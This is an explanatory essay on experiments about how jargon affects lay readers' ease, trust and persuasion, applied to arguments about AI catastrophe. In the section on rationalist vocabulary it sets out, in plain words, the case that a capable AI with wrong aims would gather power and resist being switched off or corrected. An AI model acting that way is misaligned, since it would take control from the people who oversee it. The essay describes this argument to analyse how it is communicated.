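# How jargon affects lay trust and engagement, and what that implies for arguments about AI catastrophe

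## What jargon is and how reactions to it are measured

Jargon is specialised vocabulary that members of a group use with one another and outsiders rarely meet. Scientists, doctors, lawyers and online communities all have their own. Psychologists and communication researchers have run experiments on how lay readers, meaning readers without training in the field, react to it. The experiments bear on two practical questions, whether jargon puts lay readers off an argument and whether defining the terms helps.

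Both questions matter to people who warn that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, because they often use the vocabulary of one internet community. No published experiment appears to have compared how readers react to the same argument of this kind with the jargon, with the jargon defined, and in plain words. Any answer for AI is therefore an inference from studies of other subjects, such as surgical robots, flood warnings and cancer results.

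### Unfamiliar words, acronyms and ordinary words in disguise

Sharon and Baram-Tsabari (2014), in *Measuring Mumbo-Jumbo*, coined "jargonness" for the degree to which a word is used mainly by scientists and rarely elsewhere. On this view jargon is a matter of degree, so researchers have to choose a cutoff, and they disagree about where it should be. Coleman and Lin (2026), in *Effect of a Clear Communication Training on Medical Residents’ Use of Jargon*, counted the jargon in 421 messages from trainee doctors to patients. They found no consensus definition of medical jargon and no validated way to decide when a term is unfamiliar, so they counted every term with a special meaning in health care, including "doctor". Another team had left out terms it thought were commonly known, such as "blood pressure". The "jargon version" of a text can therefore contain little jargon in one study and a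 lot in another, which may explain some of the disagreement between results.

Readers can tell at once that they don't know some jargon, such as "laparoscopy" (keyhole surgery). Acronyms are just as opaque and give them less to guess from. Gotlieb, Praska and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases*, asked 215 adults without medical training, all visitors to the Minnesota State Fair, what various phrases would mean coming from a doctor. Only 9% knew "febrile" (feverish). Only 11% understood an instruction to be "NPO", while 75% understood the same instruction as "nothing by mouth". About 65% of the participants had a bachelor's degree, so the general public would probably do no better.

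Ordinary words with a special meaning cause a different problem, because the reader has no reason to stop and check them. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo, writing in WAMC's *The Dangers Of Hidden Jargon In Communicating Science*, calls this hidden jargon. Her main example is "significant". A statistically significant result has passed a preset threshold in a test, but it may still be too small to matter. In the Minnesota survey, only 21% realised that "impressive" findings on an X-ray are generally bad news, which is worse than random guessing among the three options of good news, bad news and unsure. More people connected an "occult infection" with a curse than knew that it meant a hidden infection.

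A special meaning can also become common knowledge. In the same survey, 96% correctly took a "negative" cancer screening as good news, and Gotlieb and colleagues suspect that COVID-19 testing had taught people this meaning. Much of the talk about AI risk uses ordinary words with special meanings. Most people associate "alignment" with car wheels or paragraphs, and "takeoff" with aeroplanes. Lombrozo thinks the worst cases are those in which the expert does not notice the special meaning either.

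Specialists are poor judges of what outsiders know. Sharon and Baram-Tsabari describe a "curse of knowledge" in which students who know a technical term overestimate how many other people know it. In another study they cite, more than 85% of science students recognised that a word like "epigenetic" needs a definition for general readers, but the students then used advanced jargon freely to describe their own work. Small misjudgements matter because, by the estimate Sharon and Baram-Tsabari use, a reader must know at least 98% of the words in an English text to understand it.

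### Processing fluency

Jargon can put readers off because they don't understand it, and psychologists have proposed that it can also do so by making a text feel harder to process. Processing fluency is how easy a text, a name or a picture feels to take in. Schwarz et al. (2021), a review of several decades of experiments, describes this feeling as information that people use when they make judgements. Easy processing feels mildly pleasant and familiar, while difficult processing feels unpleasant and strange. But people notice the feeling more readily than its cause. Struggling with a page feels much the same whether the reader is tired, the light is poor or the argument is incoherent, so readers tend to hold the difficulty against whatever they are judging.

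In one experiment from the review, Song and Schwarz gave people an exercise routine or a recipe in either a plain font or a hard-to-read one. People who got the hard-to-read font expected the activity to take longer and be more complicated, and they were less willing to try it. Other researchers found that a difficult font stops influencing people once they realise that the font is the problem. This is the best evidence that people mistake difficulty in reading for difficulty in the activity, because if the reading difficulty put them off directly, it would still do so after they had noticed the font.

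Readers who find jargon unpleasant may blame the subject, the writer or themselves. In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (2019), Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues expected readers to hold the unpleasant feeling against the subject, in their case new technologies. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006), Oppenheimer found in three experiments that readers judged writers less intelligent the more complex their wording was. In Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people’s interest in science, politics* (2020), Hillary Shulman, who led a series of jargon experiments there, describes people who said after encountering jargon that they were not really good at science.

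The same feeling of difficulty can lead to opposite conclusions, depending on which everyday explanation comes to mind. Schwarz et al. report that consumers who read about a service in a hard-to-read font thought the provider more skilled, and that diners took an awkward font on a menu as a sign of an upscale restaurant. A reader could, in principle, take hard words as proof that the author knows the subject. Some of the effects are also fragile. In an earlier study, people rated invented food additives as more harmful when the names were hard to pronounce, but when Bahník and Vranka repeated the test, they found the effect with the original names and not with new ones.

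If jargon loses readers because they do not know what the words mean, defining the words should win them back. But a definition may come too late if readers are put off by how difficult the text feels, and in the Ohio State work definitions did not make the text feel easier.

### What the studies measure

Researchers usually measure fluency by how easy a text feels to read. They ask readers how far they agree, typically on a seven-point scale, with statements such as "the passage felt easy to read", which *Don't dumb it down* (Shulman and Bullock, 2020) used. Schwarz et al. note that this reported feeling predicts people's judgements better than their processing speed does, and that one plain question works as well as five. A similar measure, comprehensibility, is the reader's own rating of how understandable a text is. Neither rating shows whether the reader understood the text.

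Researchers need a test to find out whether readers understand jargon. Gotlieb and colleagues had people write down what a phrase meant, and two researchers marked the answers independently. Many jargon experiments don't test comprehension, and Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure it directly. Readability formulas can't replace a test because they mostly count syllables and measure sentence length, so they rate "Plants fix carbon" as easy even though "fix" has a technical meaning there.

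Explanatory satisfaction is how good the reader thinks an explanation is. It is distinct from comprehensibility, and the two can move in opposite directions. *Scientific jargon can be 'satisfying' — but misleading* (Rogers and Shulman, 2025) discusses nine experiments in which jargon could make a weak explanation more satisfying.

Trust in the author has three parts: expertise, integrity (honesty) and benevolence (good will towards the reader). Each needs its own questions because a writer can seem both expert and cold. *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, an online study with 1,192 participants, measured all three, and plainer wording raised ratings of integrity and benevolence. Credibility is a narrower measure. Shulman and Bullock used items such as "The message I saw seemed accurate", which ask about the message rather than its author.

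Resistance to persuasion combines counterarguing, in which the reader thinks up objections, with a feeling of being pushed. Bullock and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed with statements such as "The scientific messages were not very credible". Interest is separate, since a reader can accept a message without wanting to hear more about the subject. Shulman, Dixon and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, measured interest in science, how strongly readers identified with the science community, and how much they believed they understood.

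Several of these studies also measure how dangerous the subject seems to readers. A rise in perceived risk is a failure for a writer promoting self-driving cars, but it might be the goal of a writer warning about AI, so a result that one paper treats as bad isn't necessarily bad for someone making the case for AI risk.

### Random assignment, effect size and indirect effects

Most of the experiments randomly assign each person to read one version of a text. Gotlieb and colleagues rolled a die to decide who read the doctor's phrases and who heard them. With enough people, the groups will be alike on average in education, mood and everything else, so a clear difference in their answers can be attributed to the version. Random assignment does not make the participants typical of the public, however, and many of them are paid members of online panels.

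The effect size d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. This puts results from different scales in the same unit. If readers of a plain text give an average rating of 5.0 for how easy it felt to read, readers of a jargon version give 4.5, and the standard deviation is 1, then d is 0.5. If the answers also follow a bell curve, about 69% of the plain-text readers score above the average jargon reader. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

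An indirect effect is the part of a treatment's effect that a statistical model attributes to an intermediate step. In Shulman and Bullock's experiment, jargon lowered felt ease by 0.74 points among people who read about federal emergency policy. Across all participants, each extra point of felt ease went with 0.56 points less resistance. The indirect effect of jargon on resistance through felt ease is the product of the two, −0.74 × −0.56, or a rise of about 0.41 points. The direct effect, with felt ease held constant, was a 0.29-point drop in resistance. Together, the two effects add up to a rise of only about 0.12 points, so an indirect effect can be sizable even when the groups barely differ in resistance.

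Indirect effects are also weaker evidence of cause than they look, because studies randomly assign who reads jargon but not who finds a text easy, and people who find it easy may already lean towards its conclusion. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure felt ease caused the resistance, perceived risk or support they measured. Asking about felt ease before resistance would help show that ease comes first, but Schwarz et al. warn that asking first can draw readers' attention to the text's difficulty and so remove the effect under study.

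### The rationalist vocabulary

Much of the English vocabulary for AI risk comes from the rationalist community, a loose group of people interested in reasoning and the dangers of AI. Its main forum is LessWrong, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Other terms came from academic philosophy and computer science, and LessWrong popularized them.

A terminal goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, not as a step towards something else. Yudkowsky wrote about terminal and instrumental values in a 2007 essay, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls terminal goals "final goals". In a 2012 paper, Bostrom gave the name "instrumental convergence" to the claim that agents with very different terminal goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as gathering resources and staying in operation. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a similar case in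 2008.

A misaligned AI system is one that pursues aims its makers did not intend. The word came into wider use from about 2014, when the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute were both writing about aligning machines with human values or interests. Evan Hubinger and colleagues coined "mesa-optimizer" in a 2019 paper for a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the one its developers trained it for. A corrigible system does not work against people who try to correct it or switch it off. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues gave this rare word its technical meaning in 2015.

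Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, usually human level or beyond. No one person introduced this usage. A hard takeoff is AI's leap from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or even hours. Yudkowsky defended the idea against the economist Robin Hanson in a 2008 exchange of blog posts. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. The term borrows the notation of probability theory, and researchers used it half-jokingly before newspapers picked it up in 2023.

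"Mesa-optimizer", "corrigible" and "p(doom)" at least announce themselves as strange. "Timelines", "takeoff" and "misaligned" look like words the reader already has, and "terminal" may suggest an airport or an illness. A writer fluent in all eight could put the case for catastrophe in one sentence, invented here but not much exaggerated: "Given short timelines and a hard takeoff, a misaligned mesa-optimizer with almost any terminal goal will resist correction because of instrumental convergence unless it is corrigible by design, so my p(doom) is high." That makes eight special terms in 33 words, where one unknown word in fifty is about the limit. In plain words, the AI catastrophe argument goes like this:

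Several companies are trying to build AI systems that can do almost everything people can do, and do it better. Nobody yet knows how to make sure such a system pursues the aims its makers intended. Whatever its aims are, more money, computers and influence would help it achieve them, and being turned off would prevent it from doing so. A capable system with the wrong aims would therefore tend to gather power and keep people from stopping it. If it were better at this than people are at stopping it, humanity could die out or lose control of its future for good.

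## The Ohio State experiment on jargon with and without definitions

The usual evidence that defining jargon doesn't undo its effects comes from one experiment at Ohio State University. Four communication researchers there surveyed 650 American adults and published the results in two papers. Bullock and colleagues reported how jargon affected resistance, perceived risk, support for new technologies and how easy the text felt to read. *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* used the same people's answers to study interest in science and how readers saw themselves. Later papers cite the two side by side, but together they are one piece of evidence.

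### Four groups and three technologies

The survey company Qualtrics supplied the participants from its online panel. Their average age was 44, 62% were women and 74% were white. Bullock and colleagues warn that the sample is not representative. Everyone read a paragraph each on self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of human tissue. Using three subjects made the results less likely to depend on the quirks of one text. Each paragraph had three sentences, which gave some background, explained how the technology works and described its possible risks.

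A random half of the participants read versions with ten jargon terms per paragraph, more than three per sentence. These were mostly acronyms and technical names for technologies, minerals and chemicals. The other half read versions of the same length that replaced the terms with short explanations and spelled out the acronyms. In the press release from Ohio State University, the jargon version of one sentence about surgical robots reads: "This system works because of AI integration through motion scaling and tremor reduction." In the plain version, the system works because of "programming that makes the robot's movements more precise and less shaky".

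The two sentences don't carry quite the same information. "AI integration" in the jargon version becomes "programming" in the plain one, so a reader who is nervous about AI could react to the jargon version for reasons unrelated to hard words. The tissue-printing example in Physics Today's *Speak plainly to attract people to STEM, study suggests* (2020) has a similar flaw. The jargon version calls the technique one of the most exciting innovations in its field, while the plain version just calls it exciting. These differences are small, but they make it harder to attribute every effect to jargon.

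The researchers also offered pop-up definitions to a random half of the participants. They underlined the jargon terms and told readers that they could move the mouse over a term to see what it meant. The pop-ups used the same words as the plain version. This produced four groups of about 160 people, who read either the jargon or the plain version, with or without pop-ups.

Plain-text readers had no jargon to look up, though according to Physics Today, some of them could hover over the simple wording to see the jargon. So only one group of about 160 people saw anything like jargon with definitions, and all the experiment's evidence about definitions depends on that group.

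Each paragraph stayed on the screen for at least four seconds. After each one, participants rated how easy it was to read and how risky the technology seemed. After all three, they answered questions about resistance and support. Bullock and colleagues give 650 as the sample size, but their groups and the numbers behind their main test both add up to 640, a difference too small to matter in practice.

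### Felt ease

Jargon made the paragraphs feel harder to read. On a seven-point scale, where higher scores mean easier reading, jargon readers gave an average of 4.57 (SD 1.11) and plain-text readers 5.27 (SD 0.90). Dividing the 0.70-point gap by the root mean square of the two standard deviations, 1.01, gives a d of about 0.69. If the answers follow a bell curve, about three quarters of plain-text readers found their text easier than the average jargon reader did.

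Chance can't plausibly explain a gap this big. The F statistic compares the difference between groups with the variation within them. It tends to be around 1 when the groups don't really differ, and here it was 76.03. But jargon readers still averaged above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so the typical reader found three sentences with ten technical terms slightly easy, though less easy than the plain version.

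People who had pop-ups found their texts about as easy as people who did not (F = 0.37, p = .543). If pop-ups had no effect, a gap at least this large would still turn up more than half the time. But this comparison includes plain-text readers, who had nothing to look up. The interaction is a better test because it shows whether pop-ups made more difference to jargon readers than to plain-text readers. There was no detectable difference (F = 0.17, p = .678).

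Bullock and colleagues don't report separate averages for the four groups, but their statistics allow a rough estimate. Offering pop-up definitions raised felt ease among jargon readers in this sample by at most about 0.08 points, though the true gain could be as high as 0.3 because samples vary. Jargon had lowered felt ease by 0.7 points, so offering the definitions made up for less than half of that loss and possibly none of it.

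That is fairly good evidence for a narrow claim, that offering pop-up definitions does little to make a text full of jargon feel easier. But the result is partly due to how the researchers measured ease. One of the statements participants rated was "A lot of the terms felt familiar to me." The jargon included "vigilance decrement", which means that people's attention fades when they monitor something for a long time. Someone who had just learned this from a pop-up would understand the term but still find it unfamiliar. So the scale partly measured whether readers had met the words before, which definitions can't change.

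### From felt ease to risk and support

Bullock and colleagues argue that jargon makes a text feel harder to read, that readers who find it harder resist the message more, and that those who resist it see the technology as riskier and support it less. They estimated the size of each step and multiplied the estimates to get the indirect effect. Their figures are for removing jargon, so a negative indirect effect means that plain wording lowered the outcome.

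| Outcome | Plain wording → felt ease | One point of ease → resistance | One point of resistance → outcome | Product | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.73 | −0.30 | 0.51 | −0.11 | 0.11 ÷ 1.26 = 0.09 |
| Support | 0.70 | −0.31 | −0.39 | 0.08 | 0.08 ÷ 1.09 = 0.07 |

In the analysis of perceived risk, plain wording raised felt ease by 0.73 points. Each extra point of ease went with 0.30 points less resistance, and each point less of resistance went with 0.51 points less perceived risk. Multiplying the three gives a drop in perceived risk of 0.11 points on a seven-point scale. The same calculation for support (0.70 × −0.31 × −0.39) gives a rise of 0.08 points. The effect of jargon shrank at each step, from 0.69 standard deviations on felt ease to about 0.2 on resistance and less than 0.1 on risk and support.

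Bullock and colleagues nevertheless describe the result for risk as a large effect, because their model explains 20% of the variance in perceived risk, or a fifth of the variation in people's ratings. But besides jargon, the model includes how easy people found the text, how much they resisted the message and whether they had pop-ups. Resistance probably explains most of that 20%, since people who object to an article about self-driving cars tend to think the cars are dangerous, whichever version they read.

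Jargon explains very little of the variance by this route. When two groups of equal size have averages 0.09 standard deviations apart, the difference accounts for 0.09² ÷ 4, or about 0.2%, of the variance, which is a hundredth of the figure that Bullock and colleagues call large. Jargon has a much larger effect on felt ease, where the version people read explains 11% of the variance.

Bullock and colleagues also don't report the difference in average perceived risk between all jargon readers and all plain-text readers. That difference can be much smaller than the indirect effect, as it was for resistance in the emergency-policy experiment described earlier. So it isn't clear from this paper that jargon readers ended up more worried about surgical robots, or less willing to support them, than plain-text readers.

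The order of the questions is another problem. In the model for risk, resistance comes before perceived risk, but participants rated the risk of all three technologies before they answered any questions about resistance. Someone who had just judged self-driving cars a threat to human safety may then have objected to a text about how exciting they were, in which case perceived risk led to resistance. The doubt that Bullock and colleagues admit about cause and effect is therefore more serious for risk than for support.

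The average resistance score was 2.96 out of 7, so most participants disagreed with criticisms of the messages, such as that they had tried to pressure readers. Removing jargon made the text feel easier to read, which lowered resistance by about 0.2 points. Jargon seems to have made readers disagree with these criticisms slightly less firmly, but not to have turned them against the text.

### How readers saw themselves

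In the 2020 paper, the researchers found that jargon weakened readers' identification with the science community, which in turn affected how interested in science they said they were and how well they thought they understood it. According to Ohio State's press release, people who read jargon also felt less informed about science and less qualified to discuss it. People who read the plain versions were more likely to say they understood the text because they were a science kind of person.

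The researchers drew on the idea of self-perception, that people work out what they are like partly by noticing their own reactions. A few words that almost nobody outside the field knows can make a paragraph about surgical robots hard to read, and the reader may wrongly conclude that science isn't for them. Shulman also offers a more social explanation, describing difficult, specialised words as "a signal that tells people that they don't belong". On that account a definition helps little, because readers have already concluded that the text is for somebody else.

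The experiment did not separate the two explanations. Readers saw a definition only if they opened its pop-up, and the underlining may have made the jargon more conspicuous, so even readers who could get definitions saw a page full of unfamiliar words.

Fort and Shulman (2024), in *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency*, summarise an earlier experiment, apparently this one, in which people who found the text easier also said they were more of a "science person". Their self-image could easily explain why they found the text easier, rather than the reverse, since people who already think of themselves as science people are more likely to know what "laparoscopy" means.

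The 20-minute survey also can't show how long the feeling lasts, because participants answered the questions about science within minutes of reading the paragraphs. Three paragraphs might lower someone's confidence for the rest of the survey without changing whether they read a science article the next day. Shulman raises the possibility in Physics Today that jargon drives people away from scientific careers, but an experiment this short provides little evidence about that.

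If the loss of confidence lasted, it could affect more than interest. Fort and Shulman ran a new experiment with 1,019 people. Some read a message about regulating technology, written in either simple or needlessly fancy words (such as "falsify" instead of "reject"). Others named either two or eight leaders of technology companies. People who found their task easier were more confident that they could follow current events, and more confident people were better at telling true claims from false ones. That is a reason to care about readers' confidence. However, the link between confidence and accuracy is a correlation, and the fancy words were not specialised vocabulary.

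### Did definitions really make no difference?

In the press release, Shulman says that giving people definitions "didn't matter at all" and "had no effect on how difficult they thought the reading was". The second statement matches the data, but the first, which is the one that spread, is much broader. Social Science Space's *jargon may be even worse for communicating complexity than you thought* (2020) repeats her remark that telling people what the terms mean "doesn't matter". A writer in Scientific American says that jargon lowered people's interest and their identification with science even when they had definitions. Shulman and Bullock write that participants resisted the information even when they were given definitions.

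The 2019 paper doesn't support the claim about resistance. Bullock and colleagues tested whether definitions changed the effect of jargon on felt ease and found that they did not. In their models of resistance, risk and support, they then only controlled for definitions. Those models estimate one average effect of jargon across people with and without definitions, so they can't show whether jargon did less harm to people who had them. That would have required testing the interaction again for each outcome. The remark about definitions in the 2020 paper's abstract also concerns felt ease.

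One result in the 2019 paper also contradicts the claim that definitions "didn't matter at all". In the model for support, whether people had pop-up definitions predicted how much they supported the technologies (B = .22, t = 2.79). A difference of 0.22 points is about a fifth of a standard deviation, and nearly three times the indirect effect of jargon on support. If the researchers used the usual coding, 1 for pop-ups and 0 for none, people who had definitions were more supportive. Bullock and colleagues don't state the coding, so the effect could run the other way.

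On the usual coding, people with pop-ups also resisted slightly less and saw slightly less risk, although neither difference was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that definitions helped, and it comes from a comparison that includes plain-text readers, but it is at least as strong as the evidence that definitions had no effect on support. Bullock and colleagues mention the result only briefly because it doesn't affect the hypothesis they were testing.

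A bigger difficulty is that the 2019 paper gives no count of how many people opened a definition. Each paragraph had ten terms, so reading every definition meant hovering over 30 terms, in a survey that paid the same either way. Suppose only one jargon reader in ten did so, and the definitions completely removed the problem for them. Each would have gained 0.7 points of felt ease, raising the whole group's average by 0.07, too little to detect in an experiment of this size. So the published data can't show whether the pop-ups failed because definitions don't work or because hardly anyone looked at them.

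This also weakens the paper's main theoretical claim, that jargon puts people off by feeling difficult, over and above any failure to understand it. Bullock and colleagues argue that jargon readers with definitions had the same information as plain-text readers, so any remaining gap must come from the feeling. But jargon readers may not have taken in the definitions available to them. The study had no comprehension test and no record of who used the pop-ups, so the remaining gap could have arisen because people didn't know what the words meant. The researchers accept that hovering added a task, possibly an annoying one, and recommend that later studies find another method.

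The experiment provides even less evidence about trust. It measured credibility only as part of the resistance scale, which combined it with feeling pressured. The paragraphs also had no named author, pictures or other context, so participants could not judge whether the writer was honest or competent. The small indirect effect on this combined scale is the 2019 paper's evidence for the Physics Today report that people who read the jargon didn't trust the material.

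The Ohio State experiment put its definitions in pop-ups, so no one read jargon with a definition beside it in the text. Alan Lightman, an astrophysicist and novelist at MIT, tells Physics Today that a writer can use a technical term as shorthand once they have defined it. Most careful writers do this. In-text definitions might work better than pop-ups because the reader doesn't have to do anything to get them, meets them before the word has caused much trouble, and can see that the writer has tried to help. Other experiments have tried different ways of defining terms, with varying results. The Ohio State experiment is a good reason not to rely on links, glossaries and hover text.

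### Later experiments

Jargon has also made messages feel harder to process in some other settings. *Jargon in the Workplace Reduces Processing Fluency, Self-Efficacy, and Information Seeking* (2025) reports this effect among employees reading workplace messages, along with lower confidence and less willingness to seek and share information. Shulman said in 2020 that she and her colleagues had found the same results across about 20 political and scientific topics. Two experiments published in 2024 found limits to this effect.

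Another Ohio State study used only the vocabulary of scientific method. In it, 209 people read a short article about a trial of a lung cancer drug, adapted from a real news story. Half read a version with terms such as "random assignment", "causality" and "ecological validity" (how closely a study resembles real life). The difference in how hard the two groups found the article was small and not statistically significant (r = −.06, p = .419, equivalent to a d of about 0.12). With so few participants, the true effect could be zero or as large as 0.4, but it is very unlikely to be as large as the 0.69 of the original experiment.

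The researchers suggest that schools teach these words early, so most people have met them before. They also admit that some of the terms had no neat everyday equivalent, and that they padded the plain version with filler to keep the length the same, which may have weakened the comparison. If the school explanation is right, jargon does harm by being unfamiliar, so a widely known technical word like "causality" may do very little harm, unlike "mesa-optimizer".

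The effect of method jargon in the same experiment differed by politics. It lowered felt ease by 0.56 points, about half a standard deviation, among liberal participants. Among conservatives it raised felt ease by 0.27 points, but this estimate was so uncertain that there may have been no effect. The researchers speculate that conservatives place more value on doing their own research, and so may feel surer of themselves when a text mentions research methods. This is weak evidence because the researchers had not predicted the pattern, the difference between the groups only just reached statistical significance, and fewer than a third of the participants were conservative. It is still a reason to check whether jargon has the same effect on different audiences, since an average near zero can hide effects in opposite directions.

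The Ohio State paragraphs gave readers no speaker to judge. In *Effects of Jargon and Source Accent on Receptivity to Science Communication* (Dayton and Dragojevic, 2024), Americans listened to someone describing science with or without jargon, in either a standard American or a Hispanic accent. Jargon made both speakers harder to follow, especially the one with the Hispanic accent. When that speaker used jargon, listeners also found the speaker and the message less credible and were less inclined to look for more information. Jargon had neither of these effects for the speaker with the American accent.

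This result is evidence against the idea that difficulty automatically turns into disbelief. Jargon made the American-accented speaker harder to follow, but listeners apparently believed the speaker just as much. Difficulty may have to reach a certain level before it affects credibility, and an unfamiliar accent on top of unfamiliar words could be enough. Alternatively, listeners may blame the subject for the difficulty when the accent is familiar and the speaker when it is not. Dayton and Dragojevic found that how easy the speech felt to follow statistically accounted for the effects of jargon, which fits the first explanation a little better. Under either explanation, the same jargon can make one speaker less credible without affecting another's credibility.

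## Experiments on jargon and trust in the author

Listeners in Dayton and Dragojevic's study could judge a speaker by accent as well as by words. Readers of a web page often have only the wording to judge whether an author is competent and honest, so an expert who writes plainly may look less like an expert.

Some nurses in Ghana seem to share this worry. In *Achieving Universal Healthcare Coverage in a Multilingual Care Setting*, an interview study, some said they used medical terms to appear serious about a patient's condition or to show that they had the expertise to treat it. One thought that critically ill patients who heard only everyday language "might not see the severity of the case". Another avoided medical terms because patients don't understand them. Both could be right, since a word like "febrile" may impress a patient who doesn't know what it means. The interviews only show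 what nurses believe about patients, but in several experiments researchers have asked lay readers directly.

### Health advice in technical and everyday words

Thon and Jucks (2017), in *Believing in Expertise*, showed 127 people health information from authors with or without medical credentials, who wrote in either technical or everyday language. Each participant judged all four combinations. Participants thought authors with medical credentials knew more and gave more credible information. Technical language lowered ratings of the author's integrity and the information's credibility. Participants were well aware of the credentials but did not realise that technical language was affecting their judgement.

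If readers don't notice the effect, a writer can't discover it by asking whether the jargon bothered them. The result for credentials also suggests that an author who can state a relevant qualification in one line has less need of technical words to prove expertise.

A second experiment from the same group in Münster, Germany, separated the three parts of trust more fully. Zimmermann and Jucks (2018), in *How Experts' Use of Medical Technical Jargon in Different Types of Online Health Forums*, had 98 people read ten forum posts about nutrition myths, on subjects such as coffee and dementia. Five posts used medical terms from Greek or Latin and included one complicated sentence. The other five used everyday German words and split that sentence in two. Nearly every Greek or Latin medical term has an everyday synonym in German, so the researchers could replace "antihypertensive" with "blood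 pressure-lowering" and keep the meaning. That makes the comparison cleaner than the one at Ohio State, where the plain and jargon versions differed slightly in content.

All the participants knew that experts had written the posts. They rated each author on pairs of opposites, such as competent and incompetent, using a seven-point scale on which 1 was the best score. Subtracting the averages from 8 reverses the scale, so that higher numbers mean more trust:

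| Rating of the author | Technical wording | Everyday wording | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 5.18 | 4.81 | 0.47, favouring technical |
| Integrity | 4.42 | 4.58 | 0.27, favouring everyday |
| Benevolence | 4.34 | 4.53 | 0.31, favouring everyday |
| All three combined | 4.70 | 4.66 | 0.07, favouring technical |

The worry about authority has some basis. Technical wording made authors seem more expert by nearly half a standard deviation, even though participants already knew that they were experts. It also made them seem less honest and less well-meaning, by about 0.3 standard deviations each. These effects almost cancelled out in the combined score, so a researcher who asked only about trust in general would have missed them. The credibility of the information hardly changed either (2.97 for technical wording and 2.99 for everyday wording, out of 5). All the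 average ratings of the authors were above the midpoint of 4, so readers were a little less sure that authors who used jargon were honest, but didn't think they were dishonest.

The gain in perceived expertise seems to contradict Oppenheimer's finding that complex wording makes writers look less intelligent, but the results probably differ because the words were of different kinds. Oppenheimer studied needlessly complex vocabulary, which anyone can find in a thesaurus. Doctors really do say "antihypertensive", so a reader may reasonably take the word as a sign of training. Readers can also overrate jargon. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025) reports that they assume it fills gaps in incomplete explanations.

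Zimmermann and Jucks also varied the supposed audience. They told 47 participants that the forum was mainly for medical experts talking to one another, and 51 that it was mainly for laypeople seeking advice. They expected readers to accept jargon more readily in the experts' forum, and the credibility ratings fit that prediction. Technical posts were rated slightly more credible than everyday ones in the experts' forum (3.05 against 2.97) and slightly less credible in the advice forum (2.90 against 3.00). Based on this result, Zimmermann and Jucks advise experts to match their wording to their audience, but the evidence is weak. They report a p value of .04 from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A conventional two-sided test would give about .08, above the usual cutoff of .05. Their findings on expertise, integrity and benevolence would pass a two-sided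 test.

Readers rated technical posts about two standard deviations lower on how well the author had adapted to the audience, and the gap was nearly as large in the forum for doctors, where technical language was appropriate. Zimmermann and Jucks suggest that participants may have been thinking of everyone who could be reading, including themselves. Outsiders who come across a LessWrong post may likewise hold its vocabulary against the author, even though the author was writing for people who know the terms.

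The participants were 25 years old on average, almost all had studied at university, and 52 of the 98 were studying or had studied psychology. Nearly three quarters used online forums less than once a month. People with less education might find the technical posts harder but also be more impressed by them, so it is hard to guess which way a broader sample would change the result.

### The easiness effect

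Other researchers worried that plain language could make laypeople trust their own judgment too much. Laypeople usually can't check a scientific claim and have to rely on experts, but a clear, simple text may make them forget this. In *The seduction of easiness* (Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues, 2012), laypeople in two experiments read scientific arguments that varied in how easy they seemed. The easy arguments persuaded readers more and left them more confident in their own evaluation and less inclined to ask an expert for help. Later papers call this combination the easiness effect.

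The texts in the 2012 study argued for claims about the causes of medical conditions. The difficult versions contained many technical terms, which the easy versions replaced with familiar words. The science was equally complicated in both, so readers of the easy text were no better equipped to judge whether the claim was true. Many similar studies used invented claims so that participants would have no prior opinion, and readers found them more convincing when the wording was easy. Clear wording therefore helps a false claim as much as a true one.

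Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, describe two possible explanations. Readers may mistake an easy text for an easy subject and conclude that they know enough to judge it. Or the feeling of ease may itself make the claim seem familiar and therefore true, as in the fluency experiments described earlier. Readers' confidence in their own judgement should account for the effect if the first explanation is right, and how easy the text feels should account for it if the second is.

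The effect also appears with real articles. In *When science becomes too easy* (2017), Scharrer, Yvonne Rupieper and colleagues gave laypeople articles written for the public and articles written for experts. According to Fradera's *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (2017), the 73 German participants, aged 34 on average, imagined a friend who wanted to know whether a health claim was true, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. They then read a genuine article about the claim without being told its source. Two of their four articles came from sources for medical professionals, and two from the popular press, including the tabloid *Bild*. Participants agreed more with the claims in the press articles, felt more confident about them, and were less likely to say they needed an expert.

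Readers rated both kinds of article as credible, so the press articles persuaded them without making the expert articles seem untrustworthy. The researchers think simple accounts may leave people feeling that they have "a fairly complete picture of the issue at hand", according to Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*. But articles from a tabloid and a medical news service differ in tone and detail as well as vocabulary, so jargon may explain only part of the difference in agreement.

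### Easy texts and prior beliefs

A later experiment included questions about the author and reported a fuller set of numbers. In *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims About Which They Hold Prior Beliefs*, Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021) recruited 66 German students and kept the 43 who strongly believed that humans cause climate change and had no technical problems. Each student read four texts of about 240 words. Two agreed with the students' beliefs, giving methane emissions or the clearing of forests as the cause. The other two contradicted them, giving solar cycles or changes in the Earth's orbit. One text of each pair was full of technical terms and abbreviations, and the other put them in everyday words. Every text stated its main claim in plain words so that students could tell which position it supported.

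| Average rating from 1 to 7 | Fits beliefs, easy | Fits beliefs, hard | Contradicts beliefs, easy | Contradicts beliefs, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the claim | 5.63 | 4.79 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Confidence in own judgement | 4.56 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 3.05 |
| Wish to consult an expert | 3.88 | 4.86 | 4.67 | 4.40 |
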